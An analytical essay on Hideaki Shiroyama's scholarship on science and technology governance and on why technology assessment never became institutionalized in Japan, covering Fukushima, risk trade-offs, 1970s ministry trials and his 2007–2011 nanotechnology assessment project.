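# Hideaki Shiroyama on Science and Technology Governance and Technology Assessment

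## What Shiroyama means by science and technology governance

Hideaki Shiroyama (城山英明) is a scholar of public administration at the University of Tokyo who studies how societies decide about new technologies. He took a law degree there in 1989 and became a full professor in 2006. He directed the university's Policy Alternatives Research Institute from 2010 to 2014 and was dean of its Graduate School of Public Policy until 2016, according to *SHIROYAMA Hideaki*, his profile at RIETI, a Japanese economic policy institute. He has also served on government advisory councils on nuclear safety, food safety and fire protection, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Hideaki Shiroyama*, and by 2024 also on space policy and AI, according to the Tokyo Foundation's *Hideaki Shiroyama*.

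His approach takes its name from *科学技術ガバナンス* ("Science and Technology Governance"; Shiroyama, 2007), a book he edited, to which Tatsujiro Suzuki, Yasuhiro Ogami and Hideyuki Hirakawa also contributed. The first two chapters explain why society needs science and technology governance, what it does and who organises it. The next three cover risk communication, the diversion of technology to military use, and self-regulation by researchers. The book ends with a round-table discussion.

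### Governance and government

For Shiroyama, science and technology governance is the set of arrangements by which experts, governments, firms, associations and citizens together manage the development and use of technology. A month after the book came out, he presented a short English version of its argument at a Tokyo symposium. That paper, *Governance of Science and Technology* (Shiroyama, 2007), starts from the point that technology brings risks and social problems as well as benefits, and that more people acquire a stake in it as these spread. One of his cases is genetically modified crops. If shoppers stay away from them, a farmer who declines to plant them avoids a real loss, and an official who makes farm policy must consider that loss too, even though scientists may dismiss the public's fear as irrational, little better than a malicious rumour. A finding by biologists that the crop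 is safe therefore does not settle what the farmer or the official should do.

Shiroyama uses "government" to mean the official institutions, which form a vertical hierarchy. He uses "governance" more broadly, to include markets, social customs, and dealings between parties who cannot give each other orders, such as a ministry and an industry association, or a national and a local authority. Here he draws on the political scientist R.A.W. Rhodes, who wrote of "self-organizing, inter-organizational networks". Government remains a participant and still makes the law, but Shiroyama claims that it does not and could not govern science and technology alone.

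Each participant also notices things that others miss. In his lecture *科学技術と政策決定* (on science and policy-making), Shiroyama calls them "detectors" of benefits, risks and problems. The fullest list of who does what is in *リスクガバナンスの制度設計と運用上の課題* (on the design and running of risk governance), slides he made after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

Scientists and engineers supply knowledge, but those from different fields see different problems and have different interests. Within government, the science ministry promotes research, while the ministries for industry, transport, health and communications mostly want to use the results. International bodies are split in the same way, with UNESCO mainly concerned with science policy and the World Health Organization with putting science to use. National and local governments handle whatever depends on local conditions. Universities train people and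 start new businesses.

Firms may do research, make products, or buy products to sell a service, so one company can be a developer in one market and a user in another. They often learn of a risk first, and may keep quiet about it if they have an investment to recover. Professional and industry associations can write their own codes and standards. In *Governance of Nuclear and Space Technologies in Post-War Japan*, presented at a forum in Osaka, Shiroyama (2017) gave the example of shipping, where industry does much of the governing through insurance schemes and classification societies (private bodies that inspect and certify ships). Citizens take part in politics and use the products. The slides include little else about them, and cover them less than any other group on the list.

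### Why experts need to talk to one another

Shiroyama wants experts to listen to the public, as much writing on science and society does, but he puts equal weight on dialogue between experts of different fields. These experts need a language both sides can follow and leaders who can link them. In a short essay, *社会課題と技術を繋ぐ仕組みと人材* (on mechanisms and people that connect social problems with technology), Shiroyama (2010) complains that engineers and administrators in Japan communicate poorly. He calls for people who specialize in working across fields, a skill that neither long-term academic research nor short-term administrative work teaches. One mechanism he recommends is technology assessment, an independent and broad study of a technology's effects on society.

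Fukushima became his main example. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, melting reactor fuel and releasing a large amount of radiation. Shiroyama has described the background several times, including in *テクノロジーアセスメント及びリスクアセスメントの枠組みと体制* (on frameworks for technology and risk assessment), written for Japan's communications ministry. In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. The method started with the largest past tsunami confirmed by documents and similar records, then varied the parameters slightly. That August a government committee, most of whose members were earth scientists, pointed out that earthquakes larger than any known one could occur along the plate boundary. Other researchers studied sediments left by the Jōgan earthquake of 869, and their simulations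 gave higher waves on the Fukushima coast. Tsunami specialists came to stress that their predictions were uncertain and that seawalls offered limited protection. Shiroyama argues that this sense of uncertainty did not reach the nuclear safety community.

In *福島原発事故と科学技術ガバナンス* (on the Fukushima nuclear accident and science and technology governance), Shiroyama blames the failure on the lack of any system for detecting new knowledge across expert communities. The 2002 warning was public, so secrecy does not explain the failure. A nuclear plant combines many technologies, so someone has to monitor developments in all the relevant fields. Shiroyama assigns that job primarily to the regulator.

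The Science Council of Japan (2016) reached a similar diagnosis, finding that geologists' knowledge had not properly reached nuclear specialists. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) instead emphasized regulation and plant design that lagged behind international best practice. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better communication would have helped if the engineers did not grasp the danger, but it would have done little if they knew enough and no rule obliged them to act. Shiroyama leaves room for the second possibility. In the Osaka talk, he calls poor communication "one cause" and adds that Japan treated accident management as a voluntary matter for operators, whose probabilistic safety assessments largely ignored earthquakes and other external events. So although the case is good evidence that experts need to talk across fields, the evidence that this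 would have prevented the accident is much weaker.

Courts can reinforce the boundaries between disciplines. In his slides on consensus and safety regulation, *技術利用に関する社会的合意形成と安全規制*, Shiroyama cites a suit over flooding at Daitō in which the judges discounted a witness partly because the witness's field was environmental earth science, not river hydraulics. In nuclear safety, Ebisawa, Ohno and colleagues (2021) still counted four divisions between fields ten years after the accident, including one between earth scientists and engineers, in *原子力安全に係わる分野横断の壁の現状と打開の方向性*, presented at a civil engineers' meeting.

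### The judgements society has to make

Once the participants are talking, they have to evaluate the technology. Shiroyama begins by distinguishing risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and scale of harm, from risk management, which decides how much of that risk to accept. Assessors usually multiply the probability of damage by its size, using data from sources such as epidemiology and animal tests. He finds that even this scientific work involves choices, such as whether to count only deaths or also injuries and illnesses, and whether to treat one huge disaster as different in kind from many small accidents.

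An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose one technology has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that harms 10 people, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that harms 100,000. Each has an expected toll of one victim a year. Over fifty years, the first will almost certainly have had at least one accident (the chance is about 99.5 per cent), and people will have learned to live with it or fixed the fault. The second has only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of any accident in that time, but an accident would hit a whole city at once, including its hospitals. A society may decide to spend more to avoid the second, or it may decide that every victim counts equally. It cannot choose between those views by multiplying probability by harm. The comparison also depends on what one counts. If a tenth of the victims die in the small accident and half die in the large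 one, expected deaths are 0.1 a year for the first technology and 0.5 for the second.

After the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, Japan tried to separate risk assessment from risk management in food safety by giving the first to an expert commission and the second to ministries. Shiroyama approves of the aim, which was to keep policy choices from going unnoticed within scientific assessments. But he observes that in practice the ministries look to the commission to endorse their decisions and so share the blame. As an example, he cites how they framed their questions to it about resuming imports of American beef. He told the Osaka forum that people should resist the idea that an allocation of risk is neutral because it is "scientific".

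Risk management also needs an account of benefits. Without one, Shiroyama notes in the symposium paper, nobody could explain why society accepts cars, whose numerical risk is high. Who receives the benefits also matters. Nuclear power and genetically modified food have met resistance even though experts rate their risks as low, and one reason he gives is that companies are, or are seen as, the direct beneficiaries. Although he offers no survey evidence for this, it fits the contrast with cars, since carmakers also profit but drivers experience the benefits themselves.

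Society also cannot take claims about risks and benefits at face value. Firms may withhold information about risks, and opponents, some of them competitors, may exaggerate them. Developers complain that critics look only at the risks, but developers also oversell the benefits to win research money. For example, a new crop variety relieves hunger in poor countries only if other conditions are also right.

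Reducing one risk often increases another. A lighter car burns less fuel but protects its passengers less well in a crash. Some early substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did less harm to the ozone but more to the climate. Wind turbines kill birds and make noise. Shiroyama's most troubling example is the infection of Japanese haemophilia patients with HIV through blood products. A court convicted a health ministry division chief because the ministry had been slow to switch from unheated products to safer heat-treated ones. But before the heat-treated products were in general use, doctors could have gone back to an older treatment, cryoprecipitate, as some professional organisations were urging. Those in charge seem to have judged the risk small compared with the effectiveness and convenience of the unheated products, a trade-off that the verdicts only touched on.

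Science will not remove all the uncertainty, so society also has to decide how to deal with it. Under the precautionary principle, authorities act before they know whether harm will occur, because the harm would be enormous if it did. Under a no-regret policy, they take only measures that would be worth having even if the harm never occurred. Shiroyama treats the choice as political and does not say which is right. Both approaches can sometimes support the same measure. He notes that protection against tsunamis may overlap with protection against terrorism, and a measure that serves both purposes is easier to defend on no-regret grounds.

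Shiroyama compares values such as individual rights and human dignity to a trump card, because they override any other risks and benefits. If animals have rights equal to human rights, for example, no medical benefit can justify experiments on them, whereas if the aim is only to reduce suffering, necessary experiments can continue. His own best example, "wrongful life" suits, shows a weakness in the metaphor. In these suits, children sue over having been born with a disability. France banned them because allowing them would imply that some lives have no value, while the Netherlands allows them on the ground that compensation empowers the disabled person. Both countries appeal to human dignity, so treating it as a trump card shows that something important is at stake but doesn't settle the dispute.

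Shiroyama includes freedom of research in governance because all of these judgements depend on knowledge that somebody has to produce. He defends that freedom as a way to organise discovery, though others often defend it as science for its own sake. In his view, new ideas come from many independent trials, and a hierarchy that hands out tasks will not generate them. Risk assessment needs experiments as well. He reports that Japan's safety rules were often so strict that applicants could not meet the rules' own data requirements with experiments in Japan, and used foreign data instead. In his scheme, society must still weigh freedom of research against the safety of patients in clinical trials, or against the chance that terrorists will use a published result.

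### Same bed, different dreams

People who weigh all this will seldom agree, and Shiroyama does not think they have to. The idiom *dōshō imu* ("same bed, different dreams") is usually used to criticize partners whose aims differ, but he uses it as advice. One group may support nuclear power or biomass energy to slow global warming, while another supports them for energy security. The two groups can back the same choice and keep their own reasons. Stakeholder analysis, the study of what each interested party stands to gain or lose, can show where such a coalition might form.

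His slides on consensus and regulation include an example that suggests this can work. At Morie Bay, in the south-western prefecture of Ōita, fishers and tourism operators changed their attitude when the issue became resource management instead of environmental protection. He describes the case in only one line, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is believable because the fishers did not have to become conservationists.

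Such a coalition lasts only while each partner still has a reason to support it, and those reasons change. Shiroyama describes how coal looks bad when people worry about the climate and better when rising oil prices make them worry about supply. He treats the climate benefit of biofuels as uncertain and notes that they may threaten food supplies in poorer countries. If the climate benefit proved illusory, half the coalition would have no reason to stay, but the plants might already exist. In a later lecture, *科学技術社会における人文・社会科学的アプローチの重要性* (on the humanities and social sciences in a technological society), Shiroyama describes this kind of lock-in, in which standards, insurance schemes and vested interests grow up around a technology and narrow later choices. Investors have good reason to want that stability, but it means a decision can keep binding everyone after the agreement behind it has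 ended.

Agreement on a technology can also hide disagreement about its purpose. Japan's nuclear programme looks like an example, although Shiroyama discusses it under the name "dual system". The Science and Technology Agency and its research bodies wanted to develop fast breeder reactors and fuel reprocessing. The trade ministry and the power companies wanted to run light water reactors using foreign technology. The arrangement held for decades, which counts in favour of his advice, but it arguably also let the country avoid deciding what kind of nuclear industry it wanted.

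Shiroyama concedes some of this in his consensus lecture, on a slide titled "possibility and limits". He wonders whether a shared vision needs to be vague enough for everyone to join, and he accepts that questions of value, such as whether people should change the way they live, may come up eventually, though not at the beginning. That order makes sense while the early steps are reversible. It makes much less sense once they can't be undone, or when the value in question is one of his trump cards, since it is unreasonable to ask someone who sees a practice as an affront to human dignity to join now and object later. Vagueness is also hard to reconcile with his wish to bring everyone's risks and benefits into the open, so a coalition that depends on it may not survive a good stakeholder analysis.

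## Why technology assessment did not last in Japan

Shiroyama wants technology assessment (TA) to be a permanent way of bringing a technology's risks and benefits into the open. Japanese ministries began trying out TA in the early 1970s, soon after the idea arrived from the United States, but none of their trials became a lasting institution. Shiroyama has studied why, often with Go Yoshizawa, a TA researcher who worked with him at the University of Tokyo.

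### What counts as technology assessment

*Activities without Institutionalization*, by Shiroyama, Yoshizawa and colleagues, defines technology assessment (TA) as a practice that anticipates the various social effects of a technology to help people define problems or make decisions about it. Shiroyama's final report on the 2007–2011 research project behind the paper adds that assessors should be independent and unbiased, and should pass their findings on to citizens, politicians and officials. Assessments that cover a limited range of social effects, or that nobody calls TA, are considered only "TA-like". Institutionalization means giving TA a formal and accepted place in government and society.

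These definitions affect whether Japan counts as having institutionalized TA, because it has long had permanent assessments of a narrower kind. For example, an expert subcommittee considers which medical treatments public insurance should cover, using a list of items that includes safety, cost and "morality and social validity". Shiroyama and colleagues class this as only TA-like because in practice it concentrates on the economics. Their claim that Japan never institutionalized TA is therefore about broad assessments. Classifying assessments by what people call them is less useful, because it groups a wide-ranging study of nuclear power with a drug toxicity test.

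### The trials of the 1970s

In the United States, TA began as a service to legislators. A congressional subcommittee called in 1966 for an early warning system for new technologies, and Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The idea came to Japan through members of a mission that visited the United States in late 1969 for the Japan Techno-Economics Society, which executives from companies such as Toshiba and NEC had founded. Yoshizawa (2008), in *なぜ日本でテクノロジーアセスメントは定着しなかったのか* (on why TA did not take root in Japan), finds that these members instead understood TA as a way to solve social problems through systems analysis.

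The Science and Technology Agency set up an expert committee in April 1971 and began with case studies of pesticides, high-rise buildings and "computer aided intelligence". The pesticide study was very broad. It counted the labour that pesticides save as a harm to farmers, because young workers would leave, which would break up families and weaken the local community. It also listed the decline of traditional village arts. It counted the surplus labour as a benefit to society as a whole, along with a fall in infectious diseases. But the agency ran the study to develop a method, and Shiroyama and colleagues found no sign that it influenced farm policy.

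In 1973 the agency tried TA on its own programmes. Its Planning Bureau feared resistance from the bureaus in charge of fields such as nuclear power and space, so five bureaus each assessed their own work. They used the exercise to justify their existing projects. A member of the Planning Bureau later admitted that there had been no serious interest in TA there, because TA had no connection with policy-making.

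The trade ministry was more enthusiastic, and announced in March 1973 that it would assess as many of its research projects as possible. From 1974 it paid outside institutes to assess technologies in its Sunshine Project, which aimed to develop new sources of energy. The Japan Research Institute, which studied solar energy, questioned the design of the whole project. It argued that if the aim was to save resources and protect the environment, the ministry should also look at insulating buildings, using less electricity and reducing transmission losses. The project included solar-powered air conditioning but no research on houses that would not need it. The ministry had no procedure for acting on such advice and largely did not use it.

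The ministry's method left little room for criticism of this kind. Yoshizawa compares it with its model, a seven-step procedure from the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation. MITRE's assessors first defined the assessment's scope and later set out possible courses of action. The ministry cut the procedure to five steps, dropped the definition of scope, and replaced the courses of action with "countermeasures". An official who followed these steps would take the project as given and look for ways to reduce its side effects.

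### Weak interest in the Diet

Shiroyama (2010), in *Limits of Past Practices and Possible Future Institutionalization of TA in Japan*, gives three reasons why technology assessment (TA) never became permanent. Members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, took little interest in it, the method required all values to be put on one scale, and there was no process for using the findings in decisions.

The lack of interest is clearest in 1977–78, when an official of the Science and Technology Agency lobbied some Diet members for an office like the OTA. People at the agency had come to see the limits of letting bureaus assess themselves. But the members had never thought of TA as something the Diet might do, and the Diet's own research staff backed away when they saw this. The agency then gave up both its case studies and its hope of a permanent system. Shiroyama and colleagues cite only one interview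 for this episode, from 2008, so the evidence for what the members thought is thin.

Interest in technology assessment (TA) grew in the late 1980s. Japan and the United States had quarrelled over revising their agreement on scientific cooperation, and politicians began to feel that Japan needed a national technology strategy. Concern about the side effects of technology played little part. In June 1994 about 150 members from different parties formed an association on science and technology policy. They planned bills for a parliamentary TA office in 1995 and 1997, but neither became law, and the association dissolved in 2002.

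Roughly a fifth of the Diet belonged to this group, so "weak interest" is too simple a description of the 1990s. Shiroyama argues that the members cared more about the Science and Technology Basic Law, which they helped to pass in 1995. TA seems to have mattered less when they bargained with officials. Yoshizawa adds that officials opposed the TA office, and that the case for it weakened when Congress closed the OTA and the Japanese government set up a new science council and a system for evaluating research projects. The government had been telling the Diet since the 1980s that such evaluation already did the job of TA, and members had not objected. If official opposition was the main obstacle, supporters of TA needed bargaining power more than they needed to persuade politicians of its value.

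### Every value on one scale

The early assessors treated a technology and the society around it as a "total system" and hoped to describe it completely, including and weighting everyone's values. Shiroyama objects that this leads analysts to drop whatever does not fit and to overlook that people may see the issue itself differently. In the pesticide study, for instance, an analyst could score the loss of farm workers as a minus for villages and a plus for industry and add the two, but this would not settle whether the issue was farm productivity or the survival of village life.

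Yoshizawa uses a classification by Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, to explain why the total-system approach made TA easy to replace. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Under "uncertainty", they know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. Under "ambiguity", they disagree about what the possible outcomes are. Project evaluation mostly handles risk, and technology forecasting mostly handles uncertainty. Society needs TA to deal with ambiguity, but the total-system approach was based on the assumption that there was none. Evaluation and forecasting could do the work that remained, and ministries could accept both. The bureaus had little reason to object to forecasting, since it was optimistic about each technology.

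This account of why TA lost its purpose is persuasive, but it does not explain what happened to the best studies. The solar assessors challenged the terms of the project, as Shiroyama would want, yet the ministry made little use of their work. Giving up the single scale also causes a problem, which appears in a later assessment of nuclear policy.

In 2004 a technical subcommittee of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission compared four ways of handling spent nuclear fuel:

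- reprocess it after a period of storage, to recover uranium and plutonium for reuse;
- reprocess as much as the plants can handle and dispose of the rest directly;
- dispose of all of it directly, without reprocessing;
- store it for now and choose between reprocessing and disposal later.

The subcommittee used ten criteria: safety, energy security, environmental suitability, economics, nuclear non-proliferation, technical feasibility, social acceptance, keeping options open, the difficulties of changing policy, and trends overseas. It concluded that reprocessing, the existing policy, was not economical unless one counted the costs of changing course. But it found that reprocessing had advantages in energy security, environmental suitability and keeping options open, and it cited the "social assets" the programme had accumulated. It therefore confirmed the existing policy.

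Shiroyama and colleagues call the comparison innovative because it applied many criteria to several options, but they object that the subcommittee never made the weighting clear. The weights can decide the result. In an invented example scored out of ten, reprocessing gets 4 for economics, 8 for energy security and 8 for avoiding the difficulties of change, while direct disposal gets 8, 5 and 3. With equal weights, reprocessing wins by 6.7 to 5.3. If economics counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each, direct disposal wins by 6.4 to 5.6. Without knowing the weights, an outsider cannot tell whether the subcommittee based its policy on the comparison or chose the weights to fit the policy.

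The subcommittee also seems to have counted the difficulty of changing course more than once, which favoured the existing policy. It was a separate criterion, it affected the verdict on economics, and it may be part of what was meant by "social assets". A single numerical scale has faults, but with one the subcommittee would at least have had to write down its weights.

### No route from findings to decisions

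The lack of a route to decisions explains the 1970s cases better than the other two reasons do. The pesticide and solar studies were broad and interesting but changed very little. The National Institute for Research Advancement (NIRA), a think tank that studied nuclear power in the same decade, had such a route. Its researchers favoured nuclear power but regretted that earlier plans had relied on optimistic assumptions, and they covered waste, safety and social acceptance as well as the technology. A follow-up committee formed in April 1977 included key figures from the trade ministry, which then used the results to change its policy on light water reactors and reprocessing.

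The trade ministry used one broad energy study and neglected another. An obvious difference is that its own people took part in the one it used. It may also have preferred NIRA's conclusions because they supported nuclear power, whereas the solar assessors had told the ministry that its project had the wrong goals.

Shiroyama's final report adds that people in the 1970s thought of feedback too narrowly, as direct input to a decision. An assessment can also change which problems people think need solving. By that standard, the solar study could have succeeded without changing the Sunshine Project if housing officials had taken up the point about insulation.

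Yoshizawa describes the opposite danger, that a direct link to decisions can distort an assessment's findings. When officials expected an assessment to feed directly into the development of a technology, they had a reason to arrange the agenda and procedure so that it reached a conclusion the decision-makers would like.

### Appropriate distance

Shiroyama calls this the problem of "appropriate distance", meaning how closely to tie an assessment to the decision it informs. A close link makes the assessment more likely to influence the decision, but it can narrow the questions people ask. He illustrates the problem with two consensus conferences on genetically modified (GM) crops. In this method, developed in Denmark, a panel of lay citizens questions experts and writes a joint report.

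A body under the agriculture ministry held the national conference in 2000, as part of a research programme in response to citizens' proposals. The panel's report covered nine subjects, including health, ecosystems, labelling, the future of Japanese farming, and the gap between rich and poor nations. The ministry was paying for a discussion whose outcome it could not predict, and it did not want the result to restrict its policies. The organisers therefore linked the conclusions only to decisions about research, and a programme to monitor GM crops followed in 2001. Shiroyama and colleagues think this limit probably made the conference possible.

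The government of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost prefecture, held its conference later, when it was about to review an ordinance to prevent GM crops grown in the open from crossing with other crops. It intended to take the discussion into account in the review. This was the first time a consensus conference in Japan had a formal link, though not a strong one, to a local government's decision.

Shiroyama suggests that such a link could narrow the range of social effects under discussion, but the Hokkaido panel's report seems broad. It covered food safety, labelling, the environment, bioethics, independent testing, the gains and losses for consumers and producers, and the effects of GM crops on farming in Hokkaido. The national panel also discussed the world food supply, which a prefecture can do little about. The narrowing in the national case came after the panel's report, which covered nine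 subjects but led to a single monitoring programme.

The evidence on influence is also limited. Shiroyama and colleagues treat Hokkaido as the exception among TA exercises, which otherwise failed to reach the policy process, but they do not show what the panel changed in the ordinance. They also understate the influence of the national conference, which led to a research programme. The Science and Technology Agency's experience in 1973 better illustrates the danger of a close link to decision-making. Its five bureaus were as close to the decisions as anyone could be, and they looked only at their own projects.

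### Yoshizawa's diagnosis

After the Fukushima accident, Yoshizawa (2012), in *Anticipatory and Participatory Governance*, blamed the ideas of engineering orientation, the safety myth and self-management for misleading people about TA and keeping it from taking hold. Engineering orientation, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, is close to Shiroyama's complaint about the total system. Self-management means leaving assessment to those who develop or run the technology, as the five bureaus did.

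Shiroyama's three reasons include nothing like the safety myth, the belief that a serious nuclear accident would not happen in Japan. The myth suggests a motive for avoiding TA altogether, because once officials and companies have assured the public that a technology is safe, a broad study of what could go wrong may look like an admission that it isn't. This explanation fits nuclear power much better than pesticides or solar energy, so it is less useful as a general account of why TA failed.

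The two scholars also differ on the remedy. Shiroyama wants specialized bodies for TA, with some link to policy. Yoshizawa warns against simply setting up an "independent" organisation or holding consensus conferences, and puts more hope in reforms that use individual participants' connections and commitment. The warning is fair because officials who believe in self-management could ignore a new body as easily as the trade ministry ignored the advice on insulation.

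Yoshizawa co-wrote the historical paper, and Shiroyama takes the argument about the total system from Yoshizawa's research, so agreement between Shiroyama and the paper is not independent confirmation.

### What one country's history can show

The 1973 oil shock may have hurt TA by making it harder to fund, without changing anyone's opinion of it. Earlier historians suggested that TA faded because pollution became less pressing and the oil shock reduced enthusiasm. Yoshizawa replies that in the mid-1970s Japan's main business associations were still calling for TA, and were citing pollution and oil prices as reasons for it. That is good evidence of what business leaders wanted, but not that TA had enough money. The Institute for Future Technology, a think tank that grew out of the society behind the 1969 mission, hoped to raise 300 million yen and found the target hard to reach after the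 oil shock. It had to rely on commissioned research and lost some of its independence as a result.

It is much harder to say which of Shiroyama's three reasons mattered most. All three were present in the 1970s, and each may have strengthened the others. Diet members had little reason to care about studies that changed nothing, and their indifference made the studies less likely to change anything. Shiroyama's final report describes its explanation of the decline in the 1970s as a hypothesis, based on documents and six interviews, mainly with people involved in TA at the time. These people know what happened inside the ministries but may be inclined to blame outsiders.

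Evidence from other countries offers some check on Shiroyama's diagnosis. *Technology Assessment in Japan and Europe* (Moniz and Okuwada, 2016) lists parliamentary TA bodies in Germany, Britain and France, so a parliamentary system of government does not by itself prevent one. It also notes that the survival of established bodies in the United States, Denmark and Belgium has been in doubt. Congress closed the OTA even though it had wanted the office and the office had direct access to it. The conditions that Shiroyama found missing in Japan may therefore be necessary for founding a TA institution, but they do not guarantee that it will last. A stronger test of his diagnosis would compare Japan with a country whose parliament founded a TA office even though its ministries were just as divided and its analysts just as attached to a single scale.

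## How he proposes to make technology assessment permanent

In his final report on the 2007–2011 project, Shiroyama begins his case for a permanent institution with the narrow, TA-like assessments Japan already has. Each procedure fixes in advance which effects officials consider. For instance, the subcommittee on insured medical treatments has little reason to ask whether the money would do more good in schools or housing.

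Someone therefore has to be free to choose an assessment's framing, meaning which technology, which effects and whose concerns it covers. Shiroyama's last premise is that the people who do this need at least independence, secure funding and a link to decisions before a TA body can be founded. Without independence, they may adopt their sponsor's framing, as the five bureaus did in 1973. Without a link to decisions, their work may end up like the solar study. They need regular funding because TA is routine work that seldom produces a discovery, so it competes poorly for research grants.

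The project's own experience provides the best argument for a permanent institution, rather than committees that a government appoints whenever a technology looks troublesome and dissolves afterwards. One of its teams spent half a year arguing about how to work before its study of carbon nanotubes got going, and each new committee might lose that time again. Another team had just finished a report on nanotechnology in food when the European food safety authority published draft guidance on the subject, and the team had to arrange a meeting in a hurry to catch up. Both cases support keeping experienced people in place, though not necessarily in a single agency.

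### Where to put it

Anyone founding a technology assessment (TA) body has to decide where to place it, who funds it, who steers it, who does the work and who receives the results. In *Institutional Options and Operational Issues in TA (Technology Assessment)* (2011), Shiroyama, Yoshizawa and Matsuo studied these choices by interviewing practitioners in the United States and Europe. For Japan, Shiroyama set out four options in a 2010 article and stressed that several could coexist.

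Shiroyama's most ambitious proposal is a national government body in either the Diet or the Cabinet Office. A Diet body could serve all parties, and Shiroyama thought the timing was good because a new government had taken power in September 2009 and there was interest in strengthening politicians against bureaucrats. But the plan then depended on that interest lasting, and the old governing party was back in power by the end of 2012. A body in the Cabinet Office would be closer to the people who write national strategy, which is both an advantage and a risk. Shiroyama would protect it by making it a "special organization" with its own standing, like the Science Council of Japan.

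Another option is a fund that cuts across ministries and pays universities, research centres and non-profit groups to carry out assessments. It would bring in many viewpoints, and no single ministry could set the agenda. Shiroyama adds that, unlike research funders, the fund must not judge applicants by novelty. His model is an American nanotechnology law that set aside a share of research spending for ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). The share could be tiny. According to the Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, the latest of Japan's five-year plans for science, the government budgeted 43.6 trillion yen for science and technology in fiscal 2021–2025, and 0.01% of that would be about 870 million yen a year. The drawback is that nobody would be obliged to read the reports.

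Research organizations could also assess their own technologies. This needs no new law, and assessors would work alongside the people who know the technology best and can still change it. It is also the option most likely to repeat the problems of the 1973 self-assessments. Shiroyama recognizes this risk and asks for a fixed amount of public money alongside various other funders. That would ease financial pressure, but assessors would still have to criticize their colleagues.

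The last option is an Asian TA centre. Many technologies cross borders, so it is reasonable for countries to assess them jointly, but Shiroyama mainly argues that a centre would help Japan take a leading position in Asian research. This is the weakest of his proposals because he doesn't explain which government would act on the centre's findings, even though he blames much of TA's failure in Japan on the lack of a route from assessments to decisions.

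The project's final report, a year later, has five options instead of four. It mostly splits up the government option and names a host for each part.

| 2010 article | 2011 project report |
|---|---|
| A body in the Diet | Research support for a lower-house committee on science, technology and innovation |
| A body in the Cabinet Office | An independent unit under a proposed strategy headquarters for science, technology and innovation |
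| The Science Council as a model, and as one possible recipient of funds | A TA unit inside the Science Council, with a stronger secretariat |
| A cross-ministry fund | A set share of government research spending, or money from existing programmes |
| Research organizations acting on their own | A TA function in a proposed group of merged national research institutes |
| An Asian centre | Not included |

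The later list is more practical, since a politician or official could see whom to approach. But the government had not yet created two of the five hosts, which had only provisional names.

### Third-generation TA

By the end of the project, Shiroyama's team saw little chance of a law to create a large TA agency, and no powerful sponsor for one. It proposed "third-generation TA" instead. Early TA relied on experts, and later forms such as the consensus conference gave citizens the main role. The new version would involve both, and a network of small bodies, some of which already existed, would share the work. The team chose the name partly because some people still thought of TA as something old that had failed, and it wanted to present TA as new.

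To divide the work between experts and citizens, the team classified assessments by which group does most of it and by whether the aim is to define a problem or to find responses to it. Any combination is possible. For example, toxicologists might compare ways of regulating a new material, or residents of a town might discuss what they want from their homes before anyone proposes a technology. The team found that European practice had been moving from finding responses towards defining problems.

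A small body is less of a political threat, spends less and can react faster. Having several funders also protects its independence, and the report recommends a ceiling on any one funder's share if parliament does not provide the money. With a hypothetical ceiling of 30 per cent, a body would need at least four funders, and none of them could close it by withdrawing.

If every member of the network chooses its own subjects, however, nobody has to assess a technology that no member finds interesting or can get funding for. The project also found that when people came from different organizations, it became unclear who had the authority to decide and who was responsible. A central agency would solve these problems, so third-generation TA is better understood as what was feasible in 2011 than as an improvement on an agency.

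### The trials of 2007–2011

The project operated as a mock TA agency for three and a half years. Tatsujiro Suzuki led it until January 2010, when he joined the Atomic Energy Commission and Shiroyama took over. Its main studies were on medical, food and energy uses of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of millionths of a millimetre.

The medical team began with 19 interviews and found that "nanomedicine" was too broad a subject, because the issues differed so much from one use to another. It settled on drug delivery systems, tiny carriers that take a medicine to where the body needs it, mainly for treating cancer. There was almost no public data on how safe or effective they were, and researchers, doctors, companies and patients had little contact with one another. The team then held three round tables of six people each between July 2009 and February 2010. Participants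 discussed cooperation between disciplines and sectors, the testing of safety and effectiveness, and public involvement. They had to write the reports and agree on the text themselves, so they could not leave the compromises to a secretariat. The method suits Shiroyama's wish for experts to talk across fields, but a table of six could include only some of the nine kinds of stakeholder the team had identified.

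The food team planned to study labelling, since its interviews suggested that consumers cared about it most, but foreign advisers persuaded it to widen the subject. This was good advice, because a workshop in September 2009 showed that neither food experts nor consumer specialists had a settled idea of what "nano" food was, so a study of labelling alone would have lacked an agreed definition to start from. Some participants could not see why anyone would want nano food. Others defended the consumer's right to know, but doubted that one label should cover such different products. The team next convened a panel of experts to sort out the uses and hazards, and published a long report in February 2011. Ordinary shoppers had little part in this, since consumer specialists spoke on their behalf.

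For energy, the team chose to study homes, reasoning that energy research tends to concentrate on supply. Citizens did much more in this study. At each of two workshops in November 2009, about 20 people discussed what they wanted from a home in 2030 and which nanotechnologies might provide it. They then ranked a set of views, and the organizers grouped people with similar rankings and plotted them on a map so that each participant could see who thought alike. The team learned that people cannot say much about their needs without a particular place in mind, so it moved the study to Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, where about 60 people attended a forum on three possible ways of living. The team's finding is useful to anyone designing a citizens' panel, but it also implies that national questions are harder to put to citizens than local ones.

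Smaller studies on urgent subjects went less smoothly. In June 2009 a student and two project members began to assess the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. They interviewed six people, including a clinician, a former patient and representatives of a group promoting the vaccine and a group for people harmed by vaccines. They meant the report for internal use, but decided to publish it when a vaccination campaign began and local governments started considering subsidies. An expert reviewer then refused to approve it, objecting that it contained little that readers could not find in a weekly magazine and that it listed possible effects without indicating how likely each one was. Further interviews improved the text but did not satisfy the reviewer. Public debate had meanwhile moved on to vaccination policy as a whole, and the team only passed copies privately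 to interested people.

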